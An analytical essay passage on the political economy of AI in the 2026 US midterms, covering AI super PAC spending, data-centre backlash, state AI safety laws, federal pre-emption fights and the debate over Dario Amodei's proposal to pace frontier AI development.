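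By autumn, the industry's money had become a liability. The Democrat in South Carolina, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Sam Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. Leading the Future finished the elections with more than $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

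A group can have a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. That money may not have changed any result, but a grateful member of Congress may still take the donor's calls, which election results won't show.

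### What the November elections decided

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that by the next morning they had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats. Several winners had campaigned against data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for a pause in construction.

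Some commentators saw a defeat for the whole technology industry. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an essay in the labour magazine In These Times, argued that companies and their executives had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and largely lost. White's total of $250 million partly supports this, but most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies. They spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone, 86 per cent of the $74.7 million the crypto and AI industries spent on the losing side of competitive races. Brown's victory is therefore stronger evidence of the limits of crypto money than of AI money.

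It is also difficult to say how many votes AI moved. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Ruddock agrees that data centres mattered but points out that voters were also angry about grocery prices, corruption and the conduct of immigration officers. A national swing that flipped seven Senate seats would probably have defeated many of the industry's candidates even if AI had not been an issue. The local ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only on data centres.

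Jobs seem to have mattered less than electricity bills. In *The year tech started losing*, Semafor described voters looking for candidates who would protect what people already had, including their jobs, homes and time. It also noted that people who owned technology shares had gained.

### Sanders, Bannon and the oligarchs

On 15 September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, spoke on the same stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 AI pause letter, organised the event. In March, the institute published 33 principles for the pro-human movement, including that humans must remain in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

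Sanders and Bannon both wanted stricter rules and attacked the technology industry's power. Sanders said that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who wanted safeguards. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed sharply about China. Curi reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026) that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology altogether.

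Whether this was class politics depends on who "the people" are. The political scientist Cas Mudde defines populism as a view of society that sets a pure people against a corrupt elite. The people can include a factory worker, a small landlord and a retired executive, as long as none belongs to the elite. A class is narrower because its members share an economic position.

By that standard, the alliance was populist. It named a common opponent, but its members did not share an economic position or agree on a claim to the opponent's wealth. Sanders on his own comes closer to class politics, since his proposed wealth fund would move shares from private owners to the public. Bannon's "people" were American citizens, and he would exclude Chinese workers along with the Chinese government.

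A coalition united by a dislike of oligarchs can agree to stop something, such as the development of superintelligence, because stopping it does not require deciding who gets what. The coalition may split if AI goes ahead and produces enormous profits, because a supporter whose pension fund is full of technology shares and a supporter with no savings would want different taxes. Manufacturers and many workers in nineteenth-century Britain could similarly both support the Anti-Corn Law campaign against the grain tariff that benefited landlords, though they agreed on little else.

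### State safety laws and the fight to override them

With federal legislation stalled, states wrote the main American rules on advanced AI. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. These laws focus on a few of the largest developers. New York's threshold, for example, is more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | In force from | Provisions that reduce danger | Provisions that allocate gains or losses |
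|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | A plan for a public computing cluster, which depends on later funding |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1m for a first violation | No major provision |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No major provision |

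Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of the three laws compensates anyone who loses a job. California's computing cluster would give universities and others access to equipment of a kind mostly owned by large companies, though only as a small exception to that pattern of ownership.

Legislators weakened even the safety provisions before they became law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, legislators cut the maximum fine to $1 million and dropped the ban, which gave companies more freedom and left the public bearing more of the risk.

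The companies object more to having many different state laws. Federal pre-emption would let a national law override them. One set of rules would be cheaper to follow, especially for a small company without a legal department. But if the national rules are weak or do not exist yet, pre-emption would also remove the protection states have provided.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing the ban. Its sponsor, the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, had worried that the ban would weaken state protections for musicians and children. Tennessee had recently given performers rights over AI imitations of their voices, so performers' economic interests helped to divide her party.

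Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025, telling his administration to sue states that regulated AI and to withhold federal money from them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate and served industry lobbyists. That judgement looks too strong, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul still signed the RAISE Act within days, with Illinois following in July. The order also told officials drafting a national law to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure alone, which suggests that even the White House did not want to fight people who live near data centres.

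### Why some rules pass more easily

Safety disclosure costs owners far less than redistribution would, so they have far more reason to fight redistribution. A $1 million fine is a minor expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, whereas Sanders's fund would take $7 trillion from shareholders by his own estimate. Some companies had also published safety frameworks before any law required it, so SB 53 made their competitors do the same.

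Safety rules are also easier to agree on because almost anyone could be a victim of a disaster. A legislator can support incident reports without deciding whether a displaced translator deserves more help than a displaced miner, a question that a tax or benefit raises immediately.

Yet data-centre restrictions, which are plainly about who bears a burden, passed more easily than any other measure. They protect people from a new loss, whereas Sanders's fund would give people a share of somebody else's gain. People tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. A town can also refuse a data centre without raising taxes, and most of the shareholders who would have profited vote elsewhere.

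Congress followed a similar pattern in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that AI companies were responsible for making their products safe. In the same week, House leaders scheduled a vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill about who pays for the electricity grid. A committee had already approved the bill 52 to 0.

The bill is popular partly because it lets members of Congress vote to protect households without making any company pay. For new data centres that use at least 100 megawatts, state regulators would have to consider making the owner pay the full cost of the new infrastructure, including anything left unused if the owner cancels. They would have two years to decide and would have to explain their decision in writing, but they could decide not to make the owner pay. The bill also exempts utilities in states that have already considered such a standard,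 and Saunders thinks this probably excuses many of the states with the most data centres. Despite the bill's popularity, Gabe Evans, one of its two sponsors, lost his seat in November.

The rules passed so far mostly cost AI companies little or affect one site at a time. A rule's chances of passing seem to depend less on whether it concerns danger or distribution than on how much it takes from people organised to resist it.

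### Who would gain from pacing AI

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay with a plan to slow the development of the most powerful AI. Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. The plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

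Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan found little support outside Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", meaning companies use regulation to serve themselves, for example by keeping competitors out.

The charge is plausible because compliance has fixed costs. Suppose tests, audits and resident evaluators cost $25 million a year. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 5 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The small company might have to raise its prices or sell itself to the large one. The large company would then gain from the rule, even if its managers had supported it only because they feared a disaster.

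In October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and he warned that it would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A chip that performs 400 trillion calculations a second would need about seven million hours to do 10²⁵ of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the training would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford, and the cost will fall as chips improve. Sacks therefore has a good argument against that threshold, but a weaker one against safety rules in general, because a minimum revenue of $500 million, like New York's, would exempt small companies however cheap computing became.

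The waiting period would distribute gains and losses differently. If every company under the rule had to wait 90 days, their order would stay the same, but foreign companies outside it would narrow the gap. A Chinese developer six months behind could catch up after two such waits, if nothing else changed. A clerk whose job AI was about to replace would receive up to three more months of wages with each wait, and a patient might have to wait three months longer for a new drug. The rule could have any of these effects without being intended to.

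Sacks had answered Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September by telling the companies that they did not need anybody's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). But a company that slows down alone may lose customers, and leading companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict supply. Sacks also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

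The companies wanted an exemption for this reason. Critics on the right saw this as a request for permission to form a cartel, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens with that accusation. A joint slowdown could raise prices, as a cartel does. Government supervision would make this less likely, since a regulator could limit the agreement to dangerous training and exclude pricing.

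Anthropic and Sacks both have financial interests at stake, so those interests cannot settle whether Anthropic's plan is a good one. Anthropic competes in the market it wants to regulate and funds a political network that supports regulation, but its plan would also let the government block Anthropic's most valuable projects. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile, says Sacks has extensive investments in AI and has steered policy to the industry's benefit.

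### Safety, rivalry and party as rival explanations

Many of the people involved would reject an explanation based on who gains and who loses. Supporters of the state laws say they want to prevent disasters, and the laws' contents fit this account well, since a movement that mainly wanted money would be unlikely to ask for incident reports. The split between Leading the Future and Public First also looks more like a disagreement about risk than a conflict between classes, since rich investors and AI companies fund both.

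National rivalry explains much of the federal government's position. When reporters asked Trump about a slowdown in September, he said that whoever wins AI wins, and Johnson warned about China while opposing a moratorium. Their concern about China may be sincere, but it also suits American AI companies, which avoid regulation if the government believes that any delay helps Beijing. If a verified agreement with China became possible, officials who cared only about the race would have less reason to oppose a slowdown, while investors who feared for their profits would still oppose it.

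Party loyalty accounts for many of the votes for Congress and much of public opinion about AI, but less of what happened elsewhere. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said the federal government should play a much bigger role in AI, on the same day that Johnson said it should not. Members of both parties sat on the committee that unanimously approved the electricity bill and joined the movement against data centres in Ohio.

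The distribution of gains and losses from AI is most useful for explaining the fights over data centres, where people could see the costs and knew who was imposing them. It explains the safety laws less well, although it helps to show why legislators weakened them. It is least useful for explaining the law on jobs. The young graduates and call-centre workers who have probably lost most from AI had no ballot measure, no large super PAC and few union contracts, and their losses changed the law very little.

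Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to push for AI legislation, though Trump can veto it. They will have to choose between bills that protect people from AI and bills that give people a share of it. Only the first kind has attracted many Republicans so far.
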